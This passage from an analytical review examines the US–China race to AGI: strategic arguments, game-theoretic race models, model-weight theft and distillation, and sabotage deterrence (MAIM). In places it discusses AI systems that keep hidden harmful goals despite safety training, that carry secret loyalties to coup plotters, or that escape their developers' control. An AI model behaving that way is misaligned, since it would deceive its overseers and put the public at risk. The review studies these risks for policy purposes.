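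Aschenbrenner shared Bostrom's view that a leader can use its lead to work on safety. He imagined a six-month delay in the middle of an intelligence explosion, which would use up a quarter of a two-year lead. A country that was only two months ahead could not delay that long without losing its lead.

He dismissed a treaty as fanciful. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union could safely reduce their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, and a side that secretly built a few more would have gained little. But if a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a side that cheated could win everything before anyone reacted. He preferred to wait until the United States was clearly going to win and then offer China a deal. In return for giving up the race, China would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the United States would not interfere in its affairs.

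Stafford and Trager's model gives some reason to doubt that offer, since a leader that is far ahead may prefer to share nothing. But the leader in Aschenbrenner's scenario has an extra motive to share because it wants to stop a desperate China from attacking at the last moment.

### Amodei's coalition and the Commission's programme

In October 2024, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a similar plan in *Machines of Loving Grace* and called it an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority, and offer to share AI's benefits with any country that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually find it better to accept the same bargain. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal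 1991", with democracies permanently ahead.

Aschenbrenner also wanted a coalition. He suggested recruiting Britain for DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea for their part in making chips. But he expected a merger, while Amodei wrote of private companies cooperating closely with governments. Amodei was also less sure that the technology would help his side. He saw no strong reason to believe that AI would favour democracy by itself, since it would improve propaganda and surveillance.

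A month later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises lawmakers on relations with China, brought the idea to Congress in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The first of the report's 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. They defined AGI as AI that would surpass the best human minds at every task, which is closer to what most researchers call superintelligence.

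The Commission proposed long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give the AI industry a "DX rating", which gives a project's orders priority over almost all others. Despite the reference to the Manhattan Project, neither measure would nationalize a lab or merge it with its competitors, so several American labs could keep racing each other with public money. The recommendation includes no safety measures, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly so that the United States could slow down without falling behind. Axios (2025) noted that Congress and the Trump administration had little interest in regulating AI at the time.

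### The regime argument

The argument for beating China because it is a dictatorship depends on four premises:

- The first state to build AGI or superintelligence will dominate the others.
- It can make its dominance permanent.
- A democracy would use that dominance better than an autocracy.
- A democracy that races will still be a democracy when it wins.

Someone who accepts all four has a reason to risk an AI disaster to win. How large a risk they have reason to take depends on how bad a dictatorship would be compared with a disaster.

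### Would AGI bring dominance?

Amodei and Aschenbrenner avoid the term "decisive strategic advantage", but *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, treats both as relying on the idea. Their claims differ somewhat, since Amodei's "robust military superiority" could leave a rival able to defend itself, while Aschenbrenner expected the leader to have complete dominance.

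Katzke and Futerman write that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage only if it improved a country's forces too suddenly for rivals to keep up or intervene, and also stopped a nuclear power from retaliating. *AI and Grand Strategy*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, assumes that nuclear retaliation will remain possible, and argues that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat to the United States, given its nuclear forces.

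The Gulf War is inconclusive evidence, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition had also already built its better equipment and trained soldiers to use it, while a country two years ahead in AI research would at first have only better designs. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would soon build the weapons, and that superhuman hacking might disable an enemy's forces without any new factories.

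Jacob Stokes is more sceptical in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). He argues that a state would still have to turn AGI into wealth, power and influence by using it for particular tasks at a lower cost than other methods, which might not always work. He lists five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power: economic growth, control over information, new weapons, loss of control, and political effects at home and abroad. Some of these could weaken the country that built it. He also advises the United States to prepare to copy or steal AGI if China gets it first, which would be pointless if the first builder immediately became unbeatable.

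Stokes writes mainly about AGI, and Aschenbrenner about superintelligence. Both could be right if superintelligence arrives many years after AGI. If it arrives only months later, a country that reached AGI second might have little time to follow Stokes's advice.

### Could dominance last for ever?

Shulman and Armstrong had mentioned permanent totalitarianism in 2011. Aschenbrenner explains how it might work, with machines replacing the soldiers, police and officials whose cooperation every past dictator needed. This is a strong argument that a dictatorship could withstand coups and popular revolts. But dictatorships have also ended because they lost a war or because the ruler died without a secure successor. Obedient machines don't solve the problem of succession. And a dictatorship can't rule out defeat by another country unless it dominates every other country, so the argument that it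 would be permanent can be no stronger than the argument that it would dominate them.

It also assumes that the dictator's AI obeys. If China built a misaligned superintelligence, the Communist Party would lose control along with everyone else. The chance of a permanent AI dictatorship therefore can't be higher than the chance that its builders solve the alignment problem.

Amodei suggests that AI might help overthrow dictators. He imagines giving everyone an AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. This would work only if dictators couldn't block it, and Amodei expects that only if democracies have the better AI. His hope is therefore another reason for democracies to win the race.

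### Does it matter who builds it?

Regime type could affect how a state races and what it does if it wins. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission argues that Xi Jinping has so much personal power that probably nobody could dissuade him from a catastrophic conflict. Aschenbrenner feared that China would take fewer precautions than the United States in an intelligence explosion, though he also considered that the Chinese government might see AI as a threat to the Party and regulate it heavily.

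The winner's regime type could matter enormously after a victory. Aschenbrenner lists the Chinese Communist Party's mass surveillance, its detention of a million Uyghurs and its suppression of Hong Kong as evidence of how it might use greater power. He admits that he does not know the Party's intentions. He also concedes that anyone with superintelligence would be tempted to crush opposition, but argues that democracies have more ways to resist the temptation.

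All this assumes that the winner can control its AI. In *The Hopium Wars*, an October 2024 essay, the physicist Max Tegmark attacked Amodei's plan for making this assumption. He wrote that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he called the race to AGI a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either of them finishes. He expected developers to build AGI before they knew how to control it, because training a model not to say harmful things doesn't remove any harmful goals it has. In that case, the winner's form of government would be irrelevant.

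Tegmark proposed that each country should instead allow only "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific goals. Countries already test medicines and aircraft to protect their own citizens, without waiting for a treaty. AGI developers would have to provide a numerical safety guarantee, as jet engine makers must show that failures are extremely rare. Once the United States and China had adopted such rules, they could press other countries to follow. This plan requires less trust than a treaty, but each government would have to believe that uncontrolled AGI is a greater danger than a rival that ignores the rules.

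A reader's comment on Tegmark's essay said the main disagreement was whether loss of control is worse or more likely than lasting authoritarianism. The reader guessed that Amodei put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 percent, and the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50 to 75 percent if nobody acted to prevent it. Someone with those estimates could support the coalition and still take misalignment seriously.

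### Would a racing democracy stay democratic?

Katzke and Futerman argue that winning the race could destroy the American democracy it was meant to protect. If a superintelligence can overpower China's armed forces, it can probably overpower America's too. A company, a project leader or a few security officials could therefore gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the country. A race makes this harder to prevent, because the project has to move quickly and in secret, and the public gets little say in it.

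*AI-enabled coups*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes how someone might use that advantage. It says the likeliest plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that they could succeed even in an established democracy. They could make a workforce of AI systems loyal to themselves, or give the systems secret loyalties that others would struggle to detect. A few people might also have exclusive access to AI that could plan a coup, design weapons or hack an opponent's computers. A single secret national project would tend to create this exclusive access, and merging the labs could also leave fewer people in a position to stop a coup.

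Aschenbrenner thought that private labs were the greater threat. He argued that a chief executive with superintelligence might overthrow the government, while American institutions had kept a powerful military under control for centuries. He suggested that the Senate should confirm the project's senior officials. But one safeguard he mentioned was that generals can refuse illegal orders. He also expected AI to give dictators soldiers who never refuse, and an American president could have the same soldiers. Katzke and Futerman thought that a superintelligence would need to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, and they doubted that a country in a race would have time to work out how to make it do so.

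Democracy could also weaken without a coup. Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that governments could drift towards authoritarianism when they worry about national security and AI makes it easy to gather information on citizens.

An American victory would still be better than a Chinese one, because a country that might lose its democracy offers better odds than one that has none. But that risk makes winning the race worth less than Aschenbrenner's argument implies.

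### Regime type and enmity

In the 2013 model, a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. A government that expects its rival to set up a permanent dictatorship will have a high e. Its e should be lower if it doubts that the rival could dominate the world, or do so permanently.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which enmity is exactly 1. The United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or gain a decisive advantage. A state that considers a rival's decisive advantage as bad as a loss of control will build, because 10 percent is less than 20.

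The answer depends on e, how bad Chinese dominance would be relative to a disaster. Suppose, for simplicity, that China would certainly keep control of its AI. Holding back then has an expected harm of 0.2 × e and building has one of 0.1, so the United States should build only if e is above 0.5. If the risk of losing control were 30 percent, e would have to be above 1.5. Someone who shares Tegmark's pessimism about control could therefore refuse to race even if they considered Chinese rule as bad as extinction.

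The physicist Arthur Compton was even more cautious about the first atomic test. He thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to take any chance of ending humanity. In the model's terms, his enmity was close to 0, even towards Nazi Germany.

A government that thought permanent totalitarianism was worse than extinction would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. Its enmity would be above 1, which Armstrong and colleagues ruled out. If both sides thought this way, each would want the other to be careless about safety, because it would rather the rival's AI failed than worked. Sharing safety techniques, as Bostrom advised, would then be against both sides' interests.

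This table shows the risk of disaster with two governments and a maximum capability µ of 1. The first two rows use the 2013 formulas. The last two extend the model to values it originally excluded.

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **e = 0.5** | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| **e = 1** | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| **e = 1.5 (extension)** | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| **e = 2 (extension)** | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

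The risk stops rising in the last column because there is a limit on how careless a player can be. With public information, the leader's safety normally equals its lead divided by e. Once e reaches 1, the runner-up is willing to abandon every precaution to win, so more enmity can't lower its safety further. The leader then only has to beat a rival with a safety of 0, so its own safety equals its lead. As a result, public information becomes the safest case when e is 2, although having no information is always safest in the original model. In reality, a government that preferred disaster to defeat would look for ways to wreck the winner's project, which the model doesn't allow.

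Another extension can represent the danger to the winner's own democracy. Suppose that a state's own success is worth only v, where v is less than 1, because it might lead to a coup. Dividing all the payoffs by v restores the original scale and gives an effective enmity of:

1 − (1 − e)/v

If e is 0.5 and v is 0.8, the effective enmity falls to 0.375, so the state should take fewer risks. But if e is 1, the effective enmity stays at 1 for any positive v, because the state considers defeat as bad as disaster and even a disappointing victory better than either. Warnings about American democracy should therefore have the least influence on people who regard a Chinese victory as no better than extinction.

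### Is less hostility still safer?

The team model implied that less hostility makes a race between labs safer, and the same is true of a race between two governments. In the table, reducing hostility (e) either lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged, whatever the players know.

Reducing hostility is harder, though. Bostrom suggested that labs could buy shares in each other or run joint projects, but shares in a Chinese lab would not reassure an American official who feared a Chinese dictatorship. People who make the regime argument also think their hostility is justified. They can agree that a race between friends would be safer and still believe that China's government is not a friend.

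It also matters whose enmity falls. If each side has its own level of enmity and information is public, the leader's safety level depends on the runner-up's enmity, because the leader is guarding against being overtaken. Suppose the United States has a lead of 0.3. The American project can choose a safety level of 0.6 if China's enmity is 0.5, but only 0.3 if China's enmity is 1, whatever America's own enmity is.

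The regime argument can make an American project more dangerous if it alarms Beijing. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman cite the phrase as an example of how supporters of an American project give China and Russia clear reason to worry about their security.

Some critics go further and say the argument creates the race it describes, a danger Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned of in 2018. Tegmark thought China was virtually certain to adopt Amodei's strategy if the West did. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, feared that leaders who believed in an existential contest lasting only a few years could justify almost anything. He compared this with the Cold War belief that one country's fall to communism would topple its neighbours, which helped lead the United States into Vietnam. He also pointed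 out that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on his own predictions. Much of the article disputes that AI could soon reason well enough to do research. Progress since then has made those doubts outdated, but his warning about panic doesn't depend on them.

Aschenbrenner anticipated this objection and said that his main claim was a forecast. He expected China to notice the importance of AGI on its own once AI companies became valuable enough. But he also urged the government to start early, so he was trying to influence events as well as predict them. In August 2026, Stokes found that AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing but was not, and might never become, the guiding aim it was in Silicon Valley. This suggests that Chinese policy was still open to influence more than two years after Aschenbrenner's essay, but it can't show how much of Beijing's shift was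 a response to American talk of a race.

The critics' point also complicates the plan to stay safely ahead. In a CNAS report (2025), Bill Drexel, like Aschenbrenner, considered near-equal capabilities hazardous and advised the United States to extend its lead as far as possible. But if efforts to extend the lead also make China more hostile, the United States needs a larger lead to be just as safe.

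Katzke and Futerman add that a large lead might provoke a war, because China might attack if it understood what superintelligence could do and knew it was losing. If China thought it could still win, it would have less reason to attack, but the race would then be too close for either side to spare time for safety.

Offering to share the benefits of AI could reduce China's enmity by making defeat less bad. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to make this offer only once it was sure to win, when most of the racing would be over. Bostrom had recommended agreeing early to collaborate, while nobody knew who stood to gain most. An early promise could make both sides more careful during the race. But China would have to believe that the United States would keep its promise even once it was powerful enough to break it without being punished.

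## 2024–2026: Theft, copying and how long a national lead lasts

Aschenbrenner and Drexel wanted the United States to extend its lead over China, but that lead helps only if the country can keep it. A company usually loses its lead gradually, as competitors hire its researchers and read its papers, whereas a country can lose its lead in a day if a rival government copies the model weights of its best AI. The race models of 2013 to 2023 leave out this kind of theft.

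### How well labs protect their weights

In RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels by the strongest attacker a lab could expect to keep out. A lab at level 1 can defend only against amateurs. At level 3 it can also defend against organised cybercriminals and disloyal employees, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes a level 5 lab as one that could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the world's most capable state hackers.

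AI companies don't publish their security levels, so outsiders have to guess. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) report that the companies are generally believed to be at level 2 or 3. Those levels would stop many criminals but not a determined foreign government. They think quick fixes over a few months are very unlikely to get a lab to level 4 or 5.

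There is little public evidence of how much this had changed by late 2026. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo called for a national effort to reach level 5, the top level. The 2026 standard for that level was only a first version, so labs were still learning what it would require.

A national project could lose its lead through leaked know-how, as companies always have, as well as through the theft of its model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the methods and know-how that make AI systems better. Weights are a file that a lab can lock away, but know-how is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and an employee can pass some of it on in a short conversation.

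### Distillation

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights. In distillation, developers collect answers from a strong "teacher" model and train a weaker "student" model on them. The practice is common and legal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' output to build competitors. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to improve an Alibaba model. A student can learn particular skills this way and cost less to run, but it won't match everything its teacher can do, and its developers still need advanced chips.

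In April 2026, the White House complained about "industrial-scale" Chinese campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a more detailed accusation that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies also wrote that DeepSeek's famously low training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of data the company had obtained by distillation.

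The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique. According to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, they objected to Chinese companies using it to keep closing the gap without paying for the research, computing and electricity behind the original models. They said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying that Beijing ordered them. On this account, copying by companies still affected the balance between the two countries.

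China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said distillation was a normal technique that American companies also use. It said some of them had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and it threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Chinese officials had been more flexible in private talks in Chengdu in July, where they said they were open to acting if distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitments.

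Prominent American developers have also built products on Chinese models, as Hsiao (2026) describes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. This differs from Chinese borrowing from American models because the Chinese companies had published the weights of the models the Americans used, for others to build on.

The two sides also disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The American agencies called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. A US official told Reuters that the US government considered it the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

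Each side has an interest in its own answer, and the public evidence doesn't settle the question. The Reuters documents show that Chinese researchers distilled American models, but not how good the Chinese models would have been without distillation. A successful crackdown would be a better test, because the gap should widen if distillation was the main reason Chinese models had kept close. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. But the United States was also tightening chip restrictions at the time, so a wider gap would not show which measure had worked.

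### How far ahead the United States is

Most estimates put the American lead over China in AI models at four to nine months. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in spring 2026.

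In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 seemed to overturn these estimates. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of coding tests. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that China had caught up. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British and American government institutes, found the model well below the best American models at hacking. Heavy use of distillation would fit this uneven result, since American companies limit how much their public models help with hacking, and a model trained on their answers can't learn from the ones they withhold.

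Other estimates compare test scores instead of dates. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, as Caixin Global (2026) reported. That gap could still mean a lead of several months. If the best American score were rising by 5 percent a year, a model 2.7 percent behind would trail by about six months.

All these figures exclude companies' unreleased models, so the American lead could be larger than they suggest. The loss could also be larger if someone stole the weights of an unreleased model. Distillation is less of a threat to such models because it requires access to their answers. A company eventually has to sell access to its models to pay for them, but a government can keep a model secret for as long as it is willing to fund it.

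The American lead in computing is much bigger. The United States had about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China had 14 percent, according to an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security. If both countries used all this capacity to run the same model, the United States could run about five times as many copies. Data centres can't be copied as models can, so theft would remove the lead in models but leave much of the advantage in using them, including for research on the next model.

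### What a shorter lead does to safety

In the 2013 team model with public information, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the United States has a capability of 0.9, China has 0.5 and enmity is 1, the American lead is 0.4 and the American project can choose a safety level of 0.4. If China then raises its capability to 0.8 by stealing a model, the lead and the safety level both fall to 0.1. The United States still wins, but the risk of disaster rises from 60 to 90 percent.

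The same theft has different effects at other levels of enmity:

| | Leader's safety before the theft (lead of 0.4) | Leader's safety after the theft (lead of 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| **e = 0.1** | 1 | 1 |
| **e = 0.5** | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **e = 1** | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Two friendly labs could lose most of a lead in this way without taking any more risks. Two hostile governments could not.

These figures apply only if the United States notices the theft. If it doesn't, it keeps its safety level at 0.4 and its score is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. China can beat that with a safety level just under 0.3, because 0.8 − 0.3 is also 0.5. The risk of disaster is then slightly over 70 percent, lower than when the United States notices the theft, but China wins. A government that discovers a theft can keep its lead only by taking more risks, so better detection would not by itself make the race safer.

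Protecting a lead can also backfire if it makes the rival more hostile. Suppose a crackdown on copying increases the American lead from 0.3 to 0.4, but China sees the crackdown as an attempt to hold it back, and its enmity rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The American project's safety level then falls from 0.5 to 0.44.

Bostrom's control system, for example, takes six months to build. Epoch AI's average estimate of the American lead is seven months, which would be just enough time, but its lowest estimate is four months, which would be too short. If a rival had just copied the weights, the leader would have almost no time.

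A pause might also change how fast the rival improves. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the United States should ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They distinguish the capabilities China builds with its own chips, talent and data from those it gets from the United States through distillation, spying and smuggled chips. If China kept up its usual pace during a six-month American pause, a seven-month lead would shrink to one month. If half of that pace depended on these American sources, and the United States could cut them off, the lead would shrink to four months.

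Even if the United States couldn't stop the distillation, a country that relied on it could catch up with a paused leader more easily than it could overtake one, because once its models were as good as the American ones, it would have no better model to distill. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers similarly warned Chinese developers that relying too much on distillation could leave them dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

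### Lock down the labs, or stop racing?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree with Aschenbrenner that the labs are badly protected. Aschenbrenner concluded that the United States should tighten their security so that it could race without handing its work to China. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a lead that rivals can steal is a poor reason to race at all.

They doubt that a slight lead would give a country a decisive strategic advantage. If AI progressed through numbered levels of capability, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leader would have to get far ahead and stay there, while rivals could catch up by stealing its weights, distilling its models or, in the worst case, sabotaging its work.

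They represent the argument with a payoff table, which starts as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then reduce the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1, because racing makes catastrophes more likely, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because even the winner may not be able to dominate. With the United States' payoff first, the result is:

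| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States no longer gains anything by racing if China holds back, but it still does better by racing if China races. Mutual restraint is now possible if each country has some confidence that the other will hold back.

This result depends on a tie. If racing alone were worth 3.1 instead of 3, each country would again do better by racing, whatever the other did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to rely much on the numbers beyond their order, but this small change alters that order.

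On the other hand, they may have understated their own argument. If a country that is behind can steal the leader's work, falling behind is less disastrous, so the payoff of 0 should rise as well. If it rose above 1, neither country would ever do worse by holding back. Stokes's advice that the United States should prepare to copy or steal a Chinese AGI also relies on the follower being able to take the leader's work. That plan would fail if China protected its weights better than American labs do.

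A fast intelligence explosion would make theft less useful, because a stolen copy doesn't improve along with the original. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such fast progress would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would dominate. They admit that their arguments about theft and sabotage are not conclusive. AI might help labs improve security, and nobody yet knows whether it will help attackers or defenders more.

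Better security would help even a country that took their advice not to race. A leader with poorly protected weights can't count on using its lead to pause for safety work, since a rival could steal the model during the pause and keep developing it. But top-level security takes time to build, and a government in a hurry to stay ahead has a reason to put it off.

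## 2025–2026: Sabotage and preventive attack

A government that falls behind in AI can try to steal the leader's work or stop the leader from finishing. It might corrupt a training run, cut the power to a data centre or bomb the building. In the race models of 2013 to 2023, players can compete only by building faster. In 2025 and 2026, researchers argued about what changes when rivals can also attack each other, and whether the threat of attack might make the race safer.

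### Why a state in decline might attack

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Bostrom mentioned such attacks early on as a danger of a race to superintelligence, and one of Miller's fictional presidents ordered one. The theory behind them is older. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states fight when the costs of war mean there should always be a settlement that both sides would prefer. One reason they may not reach a settlement is that a rising state can promise to make no new demands, but nobody can force it to keep that promise once it is strong. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight now, while it has a better chance of winning.

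In Fearon's model, a rising State A and a declining State B divide something worth 1 in every period. A makes a demand, and B either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war gets everything from then on.

- **p₁** is A's chance of winning a war now, and **p₂** is its chance from the next period onwards.
- **δ** is how much the states value the next period compared with this one, from 0 to 1.
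- **c_B** is what a war costs B.

The most that A can offer B now is everything. From the next period, A will demand as much as it can without provoking a war. B therefore compares fighting now with one good period followed by many worse ones, and it attacks if:

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

Suppose that δ is 0.5 and A's chance of winning will rise from 0.3 to 0.8. The left side is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. If war would do 0.2 of damage to B, the right side is 0.05, so B attacks. If A's retaliation would raise the damage to 1, the right side is 0.25, so B accepts its decline. B is indifferent when the damage is 0.4, which is a fifth of what B would gain by having everything for ever.

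The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If A's chance rose from 0.3 to 0.55 and only later to 0.8, B would not attack at either step, even if war destroyed nothing, because B would gain more from each period of peace than it would lose by letting A grow stronger. Powell (2006) traced all the commitment problems that Fearon had described to large, rapid shifts in power.

Fearon's model differs from the better-known security dilemma, in which each state arms to protect itself and the others arm in response because they can't tell whether it plans to attack. In Fearon's model, both states understand each other perfectly. The declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because it would otherwise have to accept a worse peace once its rival is stronger. In 1914, for example, German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would pursue a more aggressive policy in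 the Balkans and destabilise their ally Austria-Hungary. Fearon thinks this fear made them more willing to risk a war, but doubts that it caused the war by itself.

Talks and inspections can ease a security dilemma by showing that a rival's intentions are peaceful. They are less useful against a commitment problem, because a state that is peaceful now could still break its promises later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, argues that superintelligence would make this problem unusually severe because a state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore any punishment for breaking a treaty. Shulman and Armstrong gave much the same reason in 2011. The post suggests building AI that refuses to help its own country subjugate others. Rivals would then have to be sure that the country could not train a more obedient replacement.

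### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They predicted that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project to stop the rival from turning a lead in AI into domination, and that the rival would threaten the same in return. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

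Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025), reduces the argument to three claims, taking the United States as the leader and China as the state that feels threatened:

1. China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. China will sabotage American AI development to prevent this.
3. The United States will slow down rather than risk a world war.

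China has reason to worry even if it trusts American intentions, because an AI that escaped American control would threaten everyone.

A state would first spy on the rival's project, then damage it covertly, for instance by degrading a training run. If the rival carried on, the state would launch open cyberattacks, then physically attack data centres or their power supply, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI. Delaney's list of possible steps also includes hiring local criminals to cut cables, assassinating researchers, and exploding a nuclear weapon high above the United States to destroy electronics across much of the country.

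Hendrycks and his co-authors expected this situation to arise by default, but thought governments would have to work to keep it stable. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a later defence of the plan, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this would require each side to know which steps the other would take and in what order. Governments should also discuss which projects they would consider intolerable, and eventually let each other inspect their data centres. They should avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that a rival sees the protection as preparation for a bid for dominance.

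The comparison with nuclear weapons is loose. Cold War deterrence required each side to be able to hit back after an attack, so that neither dared to strike first, whereas MAIM requires each side to be able to strike first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), says this reverses the logic of mutual destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two differ and instead compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

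The plan also conflicts with the advice to protect model weights from theft. A commenter on an article criticizing MAIM said that stealing weights is arguably a form of sabotage, since it shrinks the leader's advantage. Delaney concludes that a government that wants MAIM to work might choose not to raise its labs to security level 5, so that rivals could see inside them and carry out more effective cyberattacks. That would also leave the labs open to any other state with good hackers.

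### Seeing the danger in time

A state can stop a dangerous project only if it knows how far the project has got. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that developers might hide data centres underground or spread training across many sites. Even if a project stayed in the open, rivals might misjudge what its AI could do. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that reliable observation is harder than those who proposed the plan acknowledged.

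Developers themselves have trouble predicting what a new model will be able to do. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of finding flaws in software. A finished model can also gain abilities later, through further training or better tools. Abecassis also saw a circular argument in the plan. Hendrycks and his co-authors expected the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but without inspections a state may not know when to carry out its threat.

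Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of the race itself. They argue that frightened states might attack too early even without MAIM, and that deterrence at least gives states a reason to become more open. Monitoring would begin with ordinary spying and move on to inspections. They also think leading projects are hard to hide, because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in huge data centres that give off a lot of heat.

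This addresses the worry about hidden data centres better than the worry about misjudged capabilities. Analysts disagreed in July 2026 about whether China's Kimi K3 had caught up with the best American models, even though anyone could test it. A spy trying to judge an unreleased model would have much less evidence.

### Where to draw the line

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney ask how much progress would be too much. They suggest that the United States could approach superintelligence gradually, a tactic diplomats call "salami slicing", without giving China an obvious moment to act.

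In reply to such criticism, Hendrycks had proposed drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help. He and his co-authors call this an "intelligence recursion" and consider it the most plausible route to AI dominance and a likely way to lose control. MIRI objects that a state using this line would be waiting until the last possible moment. If the process takes only days or weeks, rivals may not have time to identify it and respond. AI is also likely to take over research gradually, so nobody may notice exactly when developers cross the line.

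Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not defined "sufficiently", yet nobody has shut down the American power grid. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence behavior.

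The power grid example is only partly reassuring. An attacker who considers blacking out a country knows the act is hostile, but AI developers who make their research assistants slightly better may not know that a foreign government thinks they have gone too far. Vague limits work best when both sides already roughly agree on them, and in 2025 Washington and Beijing had little shared understanding of which AI projects were dangerous.

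Abecassis proposed drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power. Inspectors can monitor these more easily, but an earlier line would delay some of the benefits of AI.

### Too many targets

Even a state that knew when to attack might not be able to do enough damage. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded to the plan within days in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr later summarised their view that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons.

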